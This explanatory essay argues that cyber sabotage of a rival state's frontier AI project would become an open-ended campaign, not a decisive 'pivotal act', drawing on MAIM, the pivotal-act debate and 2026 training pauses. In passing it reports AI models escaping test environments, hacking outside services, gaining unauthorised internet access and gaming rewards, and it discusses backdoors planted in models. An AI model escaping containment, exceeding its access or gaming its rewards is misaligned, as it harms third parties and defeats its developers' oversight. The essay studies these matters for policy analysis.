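# Repeated cyber sabotage of a rival's AI development: why a series of attacks is not a single decisive act

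## Sabotage as a way to hold back a rival's AI project

Cyber sabotage is the use of computer intrusion to damage, corrupt or stop someone else's work. States have done this to each other's weapons programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) mentions US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and US cyber sabotage of North Korea's. In arguments about AI, the term covers attacks meant to slow or stop a rival's most advanced AI project. As of early October 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of a state sabotaging a frontier training run in this way.

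People discuss sabotaging a rival's AI project because of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the first country to build it could dominate everyone else, the countries behind have a motive to keep the leader from finishing. A cyberattack looks like an easy way to do that, since it requires no missiles and may leave no proof of who was responsible. Some strategies for the years before superintelligence therefore treat a cyberattack as a single act that could stop the rival. But if the rival is back at work within a few weeks, the attacker has to keep striking, in a campaign with no obvious end.

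### What goes into a frontier AI project

A frontier AI project is the people, chips, data, code and model weights that a company or state uses to build its most capable AI systems. The weights are a very large file of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the model does well, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can then run the model. A training run can occupy many thousands of specialised chips in a data centre for months, and the chips need electricity and cooling throughout.

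Developing a leading AI system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the hardware costs more. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, describe billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily.

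The damage from an attack depends on which of these parts it hits. If it stops a training run, the project loses the time until the run restarts, plus any computation done since the developers last saved a copy of the weights. Developers routinely save these copies, called checkpoints, so a stopped run seldom has to start over. If the attack corrupts training data, the run can continue and produce a worse model, and the loss grows with every day that nobody notices. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis thinks that developers would plausibly catch the interference well before the end of the run, since they track a model's performance meticulously during training.

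An attack on power or cooling stops the chips but erases nothing. If it also ruins hardware, the project has to wait for replacements. An owner whose model weights are destroyed can restore them from a backup, if there is one. Stealing the weights doesn't interrupt the owner's work, but it narrows the owner's lead. After any of these attacks, the researchers still know how they built their last model, which is a large part of why people expect the project to recover.

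Single training runs also matter somewhat less than they used to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training (further training after a model's main run) and from extra computing power when a model is used, rather than from size alone. Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, suggest that a state might disrupt a huge initial run fairly easily but get no early warning of a small amount of post-training on an existing model.

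### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) gives the best-known explanation of why states would sabotage a rival's AI project. It describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals preventively sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. The paper presents MAIM as both a forecast and advice.

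*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state has two reasons to want a rival's AI project to fail. The first is that the project might succeed. If the rival alone had superhuman AI scientists, it could develop new weapons faster than other states could counter them, and might even find a way around their nuclear deterrents. Its promises of good behaviour would count for little, because no other state could enforce them afterwards. A small lead might be enough if AI systems took over AI research entirely and each generation built the next, a process the paper calls an "intelligence recursion". The second reason is that the rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger every country, including the rival's allies.

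The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can devastate the other even after suffering a first strike. But in MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja restate it, a state sabotages a project when it perceives an imminent threat, rather than in retaliation for an earlier attack. They add that the risk of sabotage can deter even if the victim could never prove who was responsible.

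The attacks would come in steps. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange them on an escalation ladder with five rungs:

1. **Espionage.** A state learns what its rival is building and how far along the work is.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hidden damage makes the rival's model come out late, or worse than planned.
3. **Overt cyberattacks.** The attacker visibly disrupts the project, for instance by knocking out a data centre's power or cooling.
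4. **Kinetic attacks.** The attacker physically destroys data centres.
5. **Broader hostilities.** The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Cyber sabotage belongs on the second and third rungs of the escalation ladder. Abecassis, in the MIRI essay, sees two uses for such a ladder. It gives the rival a chance to back down, and it suits an attacker who doubts that the milder measures work and has to try them to find out. In either case, a state that starts with the milder measures should expect to act more than once. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts", which has involved more than one attack.

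In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney reduces MAIM to three claims: that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence, that China would then attack, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He gives them probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, which multiply to roughly 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, and critics have questioned many parts of MAIM, including its red lines and the credibility of its threats. For the second claim, Delaney counts the attacks as having worked only if they delay American AI development by at least six months. The attacks he considers include nuclear detonations, so his 60% for that claim doesn't estimate what cyberattacks could do alone.

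### States and companies

Delaney treats the United States and China as single actors, though he admits this fits the United States badly because many private companies there make the key decisions about AI. In his scenario China "attacks the United States", but the disabled systems may belong to a company that never agreed to serve national policy. Barnett and Scher list as an open question whether there is any precedent for states sabotaging private companies.

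Sabotage between companies differs from sabotage between states. If an American lab broke into a competitor's systems to wreck a training run, it would be committing a crime, and the victim could go to police and courts with power over both companies. No such authority exists over great powers, which leaves room for the self-defence justification that Hendrycks and Khoja offer. They say a state that threatens to sabotage a bid for total dominance is trying to preserve a balance of power. A company that is merely losing a race can't credibly claim that. The argument below therefore concerns states, including those whose targets are companies.

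### Denial, deterrence and compellence

Three words from strategy get mixed up in this debate, and a noisy party next door is enough to separate them.

Denial makes a goal physically unreachable, whatever the other side decides. For example, a neighbour carries off the loudspeakers at a loud party so the host can't play music. Deterrence uses a threat to keep someone from starting, as when a landlord writes into the lease that a loud party will cost the tenant his deposit. Compellence, a word the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, uses threats or continuing harm to make someone stop what he is doing or undo what he has done. The neighbour might bang on the wall until the music goes off.

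Suppose the neighbour can't reach the loudspeakers and can only trip the fuse. The music stops only until the host walks to the cupboard and resets it. To get a quiet night, the neighbour must either stay at the fuse box until morning or annoy the host into giving up. Either way, the host has plenty of time to come round and confront the neighbour.

MIRI's Abecassis explains that a state using "deterrence by denial" threatens to make the forbidden project fail, while one using "deterrence by punishment" threatens to leave its rival worse off even if the project succeeds. He places sabotage of the AI project itself under denial and the broader hostilities at the top of the escalation ladder under punishment. MAIM is deterrence in the plain sense as long as the threat keeps a rival from starting an intelligence recursion. Once the rival races anyway and the attacks begin, the attacker is trying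 to compel the rival to stop, though Hendrycks and Khoja still call this deterrence.

### The argument in five steps

The case against treating cyber sabotage as a decisive act runs as follows.

1. One attack costs the rival only weeks.
2. The rival recovers and resumes.
3. So a lasting stop needs continued attacks.
4. Each attack adds to the risk of detection, retaliation and lost legitimacy.
5. So the plan is an open-ended coercive process, and its proponents must judge it as one.

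The argument is against the hope that sabotage could serve as a "pivotal act", a single large action that would end the danger from other AI projects. A "pivotal process", by contrast, involves many actions by many people and institutions. The following sections test each of the argument's premises in turn.

The argument depends most on its first premise, which has the least evidence behind it. "Weeks" is an assumption, because there is no public case to measure. The sceptics give no duration either. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), raised the possibility that adversaries could not do enough damage to a particularly worrying project. Hendrycks and Khoja, on the other side, say that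 powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. If they are right, "weeks" is far too low for at least one kind of action. But a project would keep the chips it already has, and a state might not be able to impose such a block by cyber means at all.

The second premise has at least a mechanism to support it. Abecassis observes that developers can restart or go back to the last copy from before the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a country can rebuild destroyed data centres and move its training elsewhere. Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises, in which players act out an AI race between the United States and China. The two sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing more slowly. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt development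 in a game. This is thin evidence, because the sample is small, as he concedes, and the organisers' own guesses about recovery largely determine a game's result. MIRI also favours an international halt to frontier AI, so it has some interest in concluding that sabotage falls short.

A first attack may not lead to a long series of them. The rival might give up after the second or third, in which case compellence has worked. Or the attacker might run out of means. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage is viable at all, since each side strengthens its defences while the other uses up its methods, perhaps until none are left. The attacker would then be left with the accumulated risks and a rival still at work. Some attackers may also not need a lasting stop. A state that wanted only Delaney's six months, say to finish negotiating a treaty, could plan a campaign with a fixed end date.

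Hendrycks and Khoja would dispute the fourth premise. They think early, limited steps show a rival which actions won't be tolerated, and so make a larger conflict through miscalculation less likely. They also expect norms to shift until governments can easily justify such attacks. Both are predictions about how a frightened nuclear power would react to repeated intrusions. If they are wrong, a government that approves the first attack because of its likely benefits has committed itself to a series of attacks without considering their combined harms.

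## One decisive act or an open-ended process

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, coined "pivotal act" for something much bigger than a delay. He defined it in 2015 on Arbital, a website where he explained ideas about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". "Pivotal" once covered catastrophes too, but since late 2021 researchers have used it only for events that guarantee a win for humanity or make one drastically more likely.

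Yudkowsky chose a billion years as the yardstick to keep people from stretching the term "pivotal". He expected them to argue that a favourite project was pivotal because it helped a little with something that helped a little with AI. Someone might say, for instance, that unemployed truckers slow economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are harder to keep out of an AI arms race. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that each step could be true, but he objects that truckers' jobs are one of a great many influences on world growth, so they won't decide how things turn out.

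Yudkowsky's test for a pivotal act uses a deck of cards. Most of the cards are ordinary AI systems and the aces are superintelligences, with red aces for good ones and black aces for bad ones. Humanity keeps dealing until an ace turns up. A card that makes the dealing 1% slower isn't pivotal, because the same aces are still in the deck. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% isn't pivotal either, though he would be very glad of it. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal.

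Sabotage may only delay a rival, but a temporary stop can still qualify as a pivotal act. Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts includes preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, and adds that in the nice case the prevention would be in force "only temporarily". Sabotaging a rival has trouble meeting the "all" condition, because an attack on one country's project leaves everyone else's alone.

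In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) must use it to do "some single very large thing" that keeps others from building an AGI that destroys the world. AGI here means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. His usual example of such an act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that do most AI training. He offers this as a mild overestimate of how much power the act would take, not as a recommendation.

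Yudkowsky thinks that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If every powerful actor held back, that would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. By this standard, a cyberattack on the leading project does very little, since it doesn't affect the other five.

Two more of Yudkowsky's remarks about AI in *AGI Ruin* bear on sabotage. He says people can't solve the problem today because their opponents are roughly on their own level, so he looks to AGI for the extra power. Rival states with good hackers and engineers are also roughly on the same level, so each can repair much of what the other breaks. He also says developers couldn't train an AI to burn all GPUs by trial and error, because people would notice the failures and the developers wouldn't get a thousand tries. An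 attacker who plans a long series of intrusions has to expect people to notice those too.

### The loose use of the term

Yudkowsky's precautions didn't work very well. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, Raemon complained that people had begun to use the term for "things that delay AGI for a few years or decades", and guessed that most of them had picked it up from context and never read the definition. An introductory article, *What are "pivotal acts"?*, gives both senses. In the loose one, an act is pivotal if it significantly delays AI progress or limits people's ability to build dangerous AI, so a human attack on a single AI lab might count, though it wouldn't under Yudkowsky's definition.

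Some of those who replied to Raemon wanted to drop the term. One commenter thought it drew an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and tempted people into heroics. In the commenter's example, a SWAT team storming the control room could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but most of a nuclear plant's safety comes from engineers intervening in many places and adding layers of defence. Another commenter answered that AGI destroys the world by default, and that there is no smooth path of small improvements to a good future. A third found it strange that Arbital presented the vocabulary of perhaps half a dozen people as a whole field's.

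That last complaint is fair, and nobody has to use "pivotal" the way Yudkowsky does. But the loose sense is risky in an argument about sabotage, because someone can show that an attack would delay a rival, call it pivotal on that basis, and leave listeners to assume that the danger would then be over. Raemon advised people who dislike the strict concept to stop using the word rather than loosen its meaning.

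### Pivotal processes

AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity needs to change course, but he doesn't want a single actor to bring about the change. His *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) distinguishes the change itself from how people achieve it. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet is far more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed this system on the world. Several states and companies could reach the same outcome through a pivotal process, with each putting part of the system in place, such as by designing the emitters or installing them in different jurisdictions.

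Critch thinks an open-ended process is safer than a single decisive act because it changes the world piece by piece. He also thinks it is easier, because a lab that plans to transform the world by itself alarms everyone else. He doesn't claim that humanity will succeed, since it would have to solve a great many coordination problems along the way.

Yudkowsky replied under Critch's post by asking what violence Critch had in mind for countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. Another commenter asked what the system would do about a rogue AI in China or Russia if those countries hadn't already agreed to it. Critch defines a process by the number of actors, but many actors can still force something on a country that doesn't want it, and to that country the process would look a lot like an act.

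Consent therefore matters as well as the number of participants. MAIM resembles a pivotal process in that it involves several states, but no state agrees to the attacks on its own project, and the states aren't building anything together. Each would be relying on the others' fear, which has to last as long as the danger does.

### Four plans for sabotage

It also matters how long a plan takes and whether the danger is over when it ends. The table compares Yudkowsky's and Critch's ideas with four plans in which one state attacks one rival.

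| | Who acts | Does the target consent? | How long does it last? | Is the danger over afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act | One actor | It doesn't have to | Briefly, or as long as the actor needs | Yes, or it is far smaller |
| Pivotal process | Many states and institutions | Mostly | Probably years | Yes, if the process succeeds |
| One-week burst that ends the project for good | One state | No | A week | Only the danger from that project |
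| Six-month bridge to a lasting settlement | One state, then everyone who signs | No at first, then yes under pressure | Six months of attacks, then the life of the settlement | Only if the settlement holds and covers enough projects |
| Campaign with no planned end | One state | No | Indefinitely | No |
| Attack after every rebuilding | One state | No | As long as the rival keeps rebuilding | No |

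One act can have many parts. Yudkowsky treats burning all GPUs as one act, even though it would mean destroying millions of chips in many buildings. So if a state made a dozen attacks in a week and the rival's project never recovered, those attacks would together amount to one act.

Whether the sabotage was pivotal would depend on which other developers could reach superintelligence. If the rival had the only other project capable of it, ending that project might completely change humanity's prospects, provided the attacker's own project was safe. If other projects were also capable, the next developer would take the rival's place. The rival's researchers would also keep their know-how, so their project would probably end for good only if the attacks frightened their government into giving up, and coercion usually takes longer to achieve that.

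In the six-month bridge, a state disrupts its rival's work while diplomats negotiate limits on AI, and the limits then hold. The sabotage isn't pivotal by itself, because the rival could resume work once the attacks stopped, but the settlement might be. If enough states joined and each enforced the limits at home, the result would be close to Critch's pivotal process, though he wouldn't like that it began with coercion.

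It is doubtful that the rival would be consenting freely if it signed an agreement while the attacker was sabotaging its data centres, and it would have less reason to keep to the agreement once its defences improved. The attacker also can't know at the start that the plan will end in an agreement. If the talks collapse in the fifth month, it must either stop without one or continue the attacks with no end date.

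In a campaign with no planned end, the attacker disrupts the rival whenever it finds an opening. This could be quite effective without being pivotal. If it halved the rival's speed, a two-year project would take four years, but it would still finish. In Yudkowsky's card analogy, he dismisses a card that slows the dealing by only 1%. Halving the speed is a far bigger effect, but it leaves the same aces in the deck unless somebody does something about them in the meantime.

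In one version of this plan, each attack stops the project completely, and the attacker strikes again only after the rival has rebuilt. A year might pass between attacks, so each one could look decisive to the officials who ordered it. But when the next attack is needed depends on how quickly the rival rebuilds. The attacker has to notice every rebuilding, and each time it needs a method that still works and a government still willing to use it.

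The campaign with no planned end and the attack after every rebuilding fit neither definition. One state imposes them on another, as in a pivotal act, but they never end the danger. They are unfinished, like a pivotal process still under way, but the participants in Critch's process are building something they could one day complete, and a saboteur who strikes only to undo the last repair is not.

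A decent objection to excluding a cyberattack repeated after every rebuilding is that burning all GPUs would also need repeating, because factories would make more of them. One commenter on Raemon's post observed that Yudkowsky's examples generally let the actor delay AGI for as long as necessary. A state that could repeat its cyberattack at will would have much the same ability.

The two cases differ in how far ahead the attacker is. Yudkowsky imagines an actor whose AGI can do things nobody else can, so it could also deal with the new factories. A state that relies on sabotage before superintelligence has no such lead, and it could lose any of the contests that follow. If it did gain that lead, its repeated attacks could become a pivotal act. They would also amount to permanent control over another country's computing, which is a much larger proposal than a cyberattack.

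### What the bought time is for

A delay can be pivotal if somebody has a plan for using it. The same commenter gave the example of a second plan that will make humanity safe if humanity survives for six years after AGI becomes possible. In that case, a six-year delay is enough. Another commenter's preferred act was to delay AGI by ten years and use the time to solve alignment. He expected alignment to become much easier once researchers knew what AGI looked like, but still to take longer than six months, which was his estimate of OpenAI's lead over the rest of the world in 2022.

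This is the best defence of a bounded campaign, and even the strict definition allows for it. One of Arbital's examples is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. Yudkowsky counts this as pivotal, although the researchers would still have to solve alignment and might fail. At that speed, each researcher would get about 190 years of working time per calendar week. A few weeks can therefore be enough if someone can do centuries of work in them.

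Nobody has fifty such researchers, and with ordinary ones Delaney's six months looks short. It is a twentieth of the ten years that Raemon's commenter wanted. AI systems that speed up research would make each month more valuable, but they would also speed up the rival once its project was running again, and every other developer in the meantime. The attacker also has its own project, and if it spends the six months racing ahead, the sabotage will have increased its lead without bringing the alignment problem closer to a solution.

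Raemon said that the people he had heard calling a delay pivotal had no plan for the extra time, and that some of them seemed not to have realized this until he mentioned it. These were conversations among people who think a great deal about AI safety, so they don't show what a government would do. But a government would need to say what it expects to have after six months that it doesn't have now. A treaty that is nearly ready to sign would be a good answer, while "We'll be further ahead" would address a different problem.

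Someone who rejects the strict definition could still value the delay. If they think safety comes from many small improvements, as the commenter who brought up the nuclear plant does, they could treat a slower rival as one more improvement. That is a reasonable defense of sabotage, but it gives up the claim that made sabotage attractive as a decisive act. The delay would then have to be worth more than the trouble it caused, and the attacker would have to weigh the two again before the next attack.

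### Two theories of force without a final victory

Strategists outside AI have described states that repeatedly use force or cyber operations without expecting any single operation to be decisive. Two of their theories resemble the open-ended plans above but differ on what repetition achieves.

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett (2022) set out the first in *Cyber Persistence Theory*. They argue that because computer networks are interconnected, states are in constant contact with one another's weaknesses. The networks also keep changing as defenders fix old flaws and new software introduces others, so neither an attacker's access nor a defender's security lasts. A state that waits for a serious attack before responding will therefore keep losing ground. It does better to keep the initiative by closing its own weaknesses and exploiting its rivals' before they can do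 the same.

On this theory, each operation can be small. A state might steal some industrial secrets every year, never doing enough to provoke a war, and shift the balance of power over a decade. Fischerkeller and colleagues expect repeated operations to produce this kind of cumulative advantage. They regard most cyber operations as exploitation, in which a state takes an advantage without needing its victim to agree to anything, and they doubt that cyber operations are much good for coercion.

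If small gains add up, repeated sabotage might leave a rival well behind in AI even though no single attack did much. But slowing a rival down is a different goal from halting it. Under the same theory, the rival also has every reason to keep exploiting the attacker's weaknesses. Fischerkeller and colleagues expect states to hold back from armed conflict because they can gain so much without it. But a state that believes it is about to lose the race to superintelligence may not hold back, especially when the attacks target the project it was counting on.

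The second theory is about physical force. In *Mowing the Grass* (2014), Efraim Inbar and Eitan Shamir describe Israel's strategy against Hamas and Hezbollah, armed groups that it didn't expect to defeat for good or reach a settlement with. Israel would hold back for a while and then strike hard at their weapons, commanders and other capabilities. The groups would rebuild, as grass grows back after mowing, and Israel would strike again. Inbar and Shamir expect each round to wear the enemy down and perhaps deter it for a time, giving Israel a temporary period of quiet.

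In cyber persistence theory, the effects of repeated operations accumulate, whereas in mowing the grass each repetition restores an effect that keeps wearing off. Sabotaging a rival's AI development each time it is rebuilt is very close to the Israeli strategy. Both have the modest aim of making the next interval safer than it would otherwise be, with no assurance that the intervals will get longer.

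AI sabotage compares unfavourably with mowing the grass in at least two ways. Israel was far stronger than the groups it was fighting, while the United States and China can each do the other enormous harm. Mowing the grass also works only if the state can tolerate some failures. If Hamas rebuilds faster than Israel expects, more rockets land, and Israel can respond in the next round. Hamas's attack in October 2023, which came after years of such operations in Gaza, showed how terrible even that kind of failure can be. A state that sabotages a rival because it fears superintelligence can tolerate even less failure, since by its own account of the danger, the rival needs only one long enough gap between attacks to finish building it.

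## How much time one attack costs, and how many a halt would need

The length of the gap depends on how far each attack sets the rival back, which is easy to overestimate. An attacker who knocks out a data centre can see the downtime, which is how long the work there stops. But the attacker wants effective delay, which is how much later the rival reaches a given capability because of the attack.

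Suppose an attack stops a rival's main training run for three weeks. The researchers can still run small experiments on other machines, study the half-trained model and fix problems they would otherwise have met later. The chips their company ordered last year also keep arriving. If the run had twelve weeks left and restarts with 10% more chips than it would otherwise have had, it now needs about eleven weeks, so three weeks of downtime delay it by about two.

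An attack can also cost more than its downtime. The developers may lose a little work despite their checkpoints and spare copies. They have to work out how the intruder got in, and the defences they add afterwards may slow them down for good. In rough terms:

*effective delay = (downtime × share of progress that stops) + work lost + any later slowdown*

If an attack stops two-thirds of a project's progress for three weeks and does no other harm, it delays the project by two weeks. Outsiders don't know what share of progress an attack would stop at any real project, and the developers may not know either.

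### The training pauses of 2026

The best evidence for "weeks" comes from companies that stopped their own training. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In response, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for succeeding. The pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest planned run had to wait longer, until 28 August.

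"Two weeks" is a simplification. Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then went through the rest of the work item by item. By 18 August some of this work had resumed, but a significant number of jobs for Astra, its next model, were still waiting for more secure systems. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest run was on hold. A lab would probably recover from an attack in the same piecemeal way.

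Outsiders can't tell how much the two weeks of downtime delayed Astra's release, because they never saw the original schedule. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the release timing as unclear, and OpenAI released the model in early September. OpenAI acknowledges that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it blames its tighter security standards for "great cost and delays to frontier research".

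OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

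Anthropic had incidents of its own over the summer, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of "several weeks" in higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, though some environments were still awaiting manual review. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on LessWrong, points out that neither company fully paused and that both were still releasing new models. Anthropic's had probably finished training some time earlier. A stop in training may therefore take months to affect a company's products, if it ever does.

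The longest pause was not a response to an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research was continuing, and that Amodei expected it to make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it. He therefore expected the pause to set the company back by less than its full length, but he didn't say how much less.

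Some readers doubted that the pause was real. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quoted the announcement on LessWrong, where a commenter wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on post-training anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the delay. It still accepts that some delay occurred, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of "more than a month" to investors in the filing for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

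These pauses lasted from 11 days to six weeks or more, which fits the assumption of "weeks". The companies mostly spent the time finding and fixing weaknesses and building better monitoring, and a lab that had just discovered an intruder would have to do the same. The pauses are therefore decent evidence of how long a lab needs before it trusts its own systems again, but very weak evidence of how long it would need to repair damage, because no attacker had broken anything.

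These cases could also lead us to underestimate or overestimate how long a victim of sabotage would take to restart. A company that plans a pause can pick a convenient moment, give its chips other work, and know exactly what it has switched off. A victim has none of these advantages and might need longer. But OpenAI and Anthropic were able to wait until they were satisfied, while a lab that thought a hostile state was about to overtake it might restart after three days and accept the risk.

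### Costs that continue after the restart

A victim that tightens its security may lose more time to the new precautions than to the attack. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the inference (running a model) that it monitors. If a project used all its computing for monitored inference and couldn't get more chips, it could do only 100/120, or about 83%, of its former work. Over a year it would lose two months of work, nearly three times as much as in a three-week stop. The real loss would be smaller, since a lab also uses much of its computing for pretraining, and research doesn't depend on computing alone.

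Security also takes people away from research. In early April, Anthropic decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Because it expected well-resourced attackers to take an interest in its new model, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Most of the teams had met their targets by early summer. A rival that responds this way loses some research time without being attacked, but becomes harder to sabotage.

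### How one attack could cost months

The delay could be much longer if nobody noticed the sabotage. Anthropic has found accidental faults in its own training both early and late. In February 2026 its staff noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards, for example by adding too many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. They went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned to do this, and lost three days of training. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, they didn't detect similar behaviour until late in training. If sabotage corrupted a run and nobody noticed for ten weeks, the developers might have to redo all ten.

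Anthropic's experience only partly supports Abecassis's view that developers would catch interference early. Its automated monitors flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the monitors missed other faults. High scores were little reassurance, since a model can get them by gaming its rewards.

Corruption might also make the rival's model more dangerous without delaying it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. If a state corrupted its rival's training because it feared the rival would lose control of its AI, it could cause that loss of control.

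Lost trust could do harm even if the model works perfectly. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden backdoors in American models, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then be afraid to use those models for sensitive work. A false claim needs no successful attack, though the United States might not believe it. A government might worry because researchers at the security firm Eclypsium have changed a model's answers without the user noticing. According to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, they tampered with the hardware under the model and greatly raised the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Nvidia, whose platform they used, replied that strong protections can block the attack.

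Distrust of a model can lead a developer to cancel its release. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) recounts a *Wall Street Journal* report that in September OpenAI gave up on releasing Astra's successor after it did worse in safety tests. A lab that suspected sabotage might scrap a model that had taken months to train, or it might keep the model for closely supervised research and lose very little time. Delaney is mostly concerned with military use, where distrust could stop a state from exploiting its lead even if it didn't delay the state's research at all.

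Destroying hardware is the most obvious way to set a rival back by months. Delaney considers AI computing very centralised at present and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. However, the delay of "years" in his review comes from a nuclear attack, not a cyberattack. Weapons detonated high in the atmosphere would create an electromagnetic pulse that damages the power grid and electronics. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, showed that code can break machines, but an attacker would have to break a great many chips in several buildings to set a large AI project back by six months. The rival could respond by hardening its data centres or spreading its training across many sites. Delaney expects this to take a lot of time, effort and money, so the defence would itself delay the rival.

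### The number of attacks

The calculations below are only an illustration. They assume that every successful attack stops all progress while it lasts and causes an effective delay of three weeks, which is within the range of the 2026 pauses.

A two-year halt, or 104 weeks, needs about 35 successful attacks. Each has to take effect just as the rival recovers from the last, because a week's gap gives the rival a week of progress. Delaney's six-month threshold needs about nine successful attacks, which can be further apart as long as the delays total six months.

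If the attacker succeeds once every twelve weeks, the rival loses three of those weeks. It advances at 75% of its normal speed and takes sixteen months to do a year's work. After two years, the lost time adds up to Delaney's six months, but the rival has still made eighteen months of progress.

The totals depend heavily on the three-week assumption.

| Effective delay per success | Successes for a six-month delay | Successes for a two-year halt |
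|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 26 | 104 |
| 2 weeks | 13 | 52 |
| 3 weeks | 9 | 35 |
| 6 weeks | 5 | 18 |
| 6 months | 1 | 4 |

These figures include only successful attacks, and some attempts will fail. If half fail, a two-year halt takes about 70 attempts. The attacker would also need another attempt ready whenever one failed, because the rival would keep working in the meantime.

Even 35 perfectly timed successes wouldn't amount to a halt if some of the rival's work continued during the downtime. Suppose each attack stops the main training run, but small experiments and other research continue to produce a third of the project's normal progress. After two years with no training on the main run, the rival would still have made eight months of normal progress. Attacking the main run more often wouldn't help, because it is already stopped. The attacker would have to stop the rest of the research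 as well, and cyberattacks probably couldn't do that for two years.

Two years may also be too short. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk from AI very small would require many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. A five-year halt would need 87 successful attacks at three weeks each. Lifland would prefer to pause and negotiate an international slowdown, and would turn to ways of slowing China down only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race.

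### When attacks get weaker or stronger

The table assumes that the thirty-fifth attack works as well as the first. But the rival will fix what the attacker exploited, and the attacker will probably use its best methods early. Suppose each success costs the rival 80% as much time as the one before. The delays are then 3 weeks, 2.4 weeks, 1.9 weeks and so on, and however long the campaign lasts, they add up to at most:

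*3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15 weeks*

The first five successes account for about ten of those weeks. The attacker could continue for a decade and never reach Delaney's six months.

Smaller declines in the attacks' effect matter too. If each successful attack causes 90% as much delay as the one before, a six-month delay takes 20 successes instead of nine. Even a 3% decline per success rules out a two-year halt, because the total delay can't exceed 100 weeks, four weeks short.

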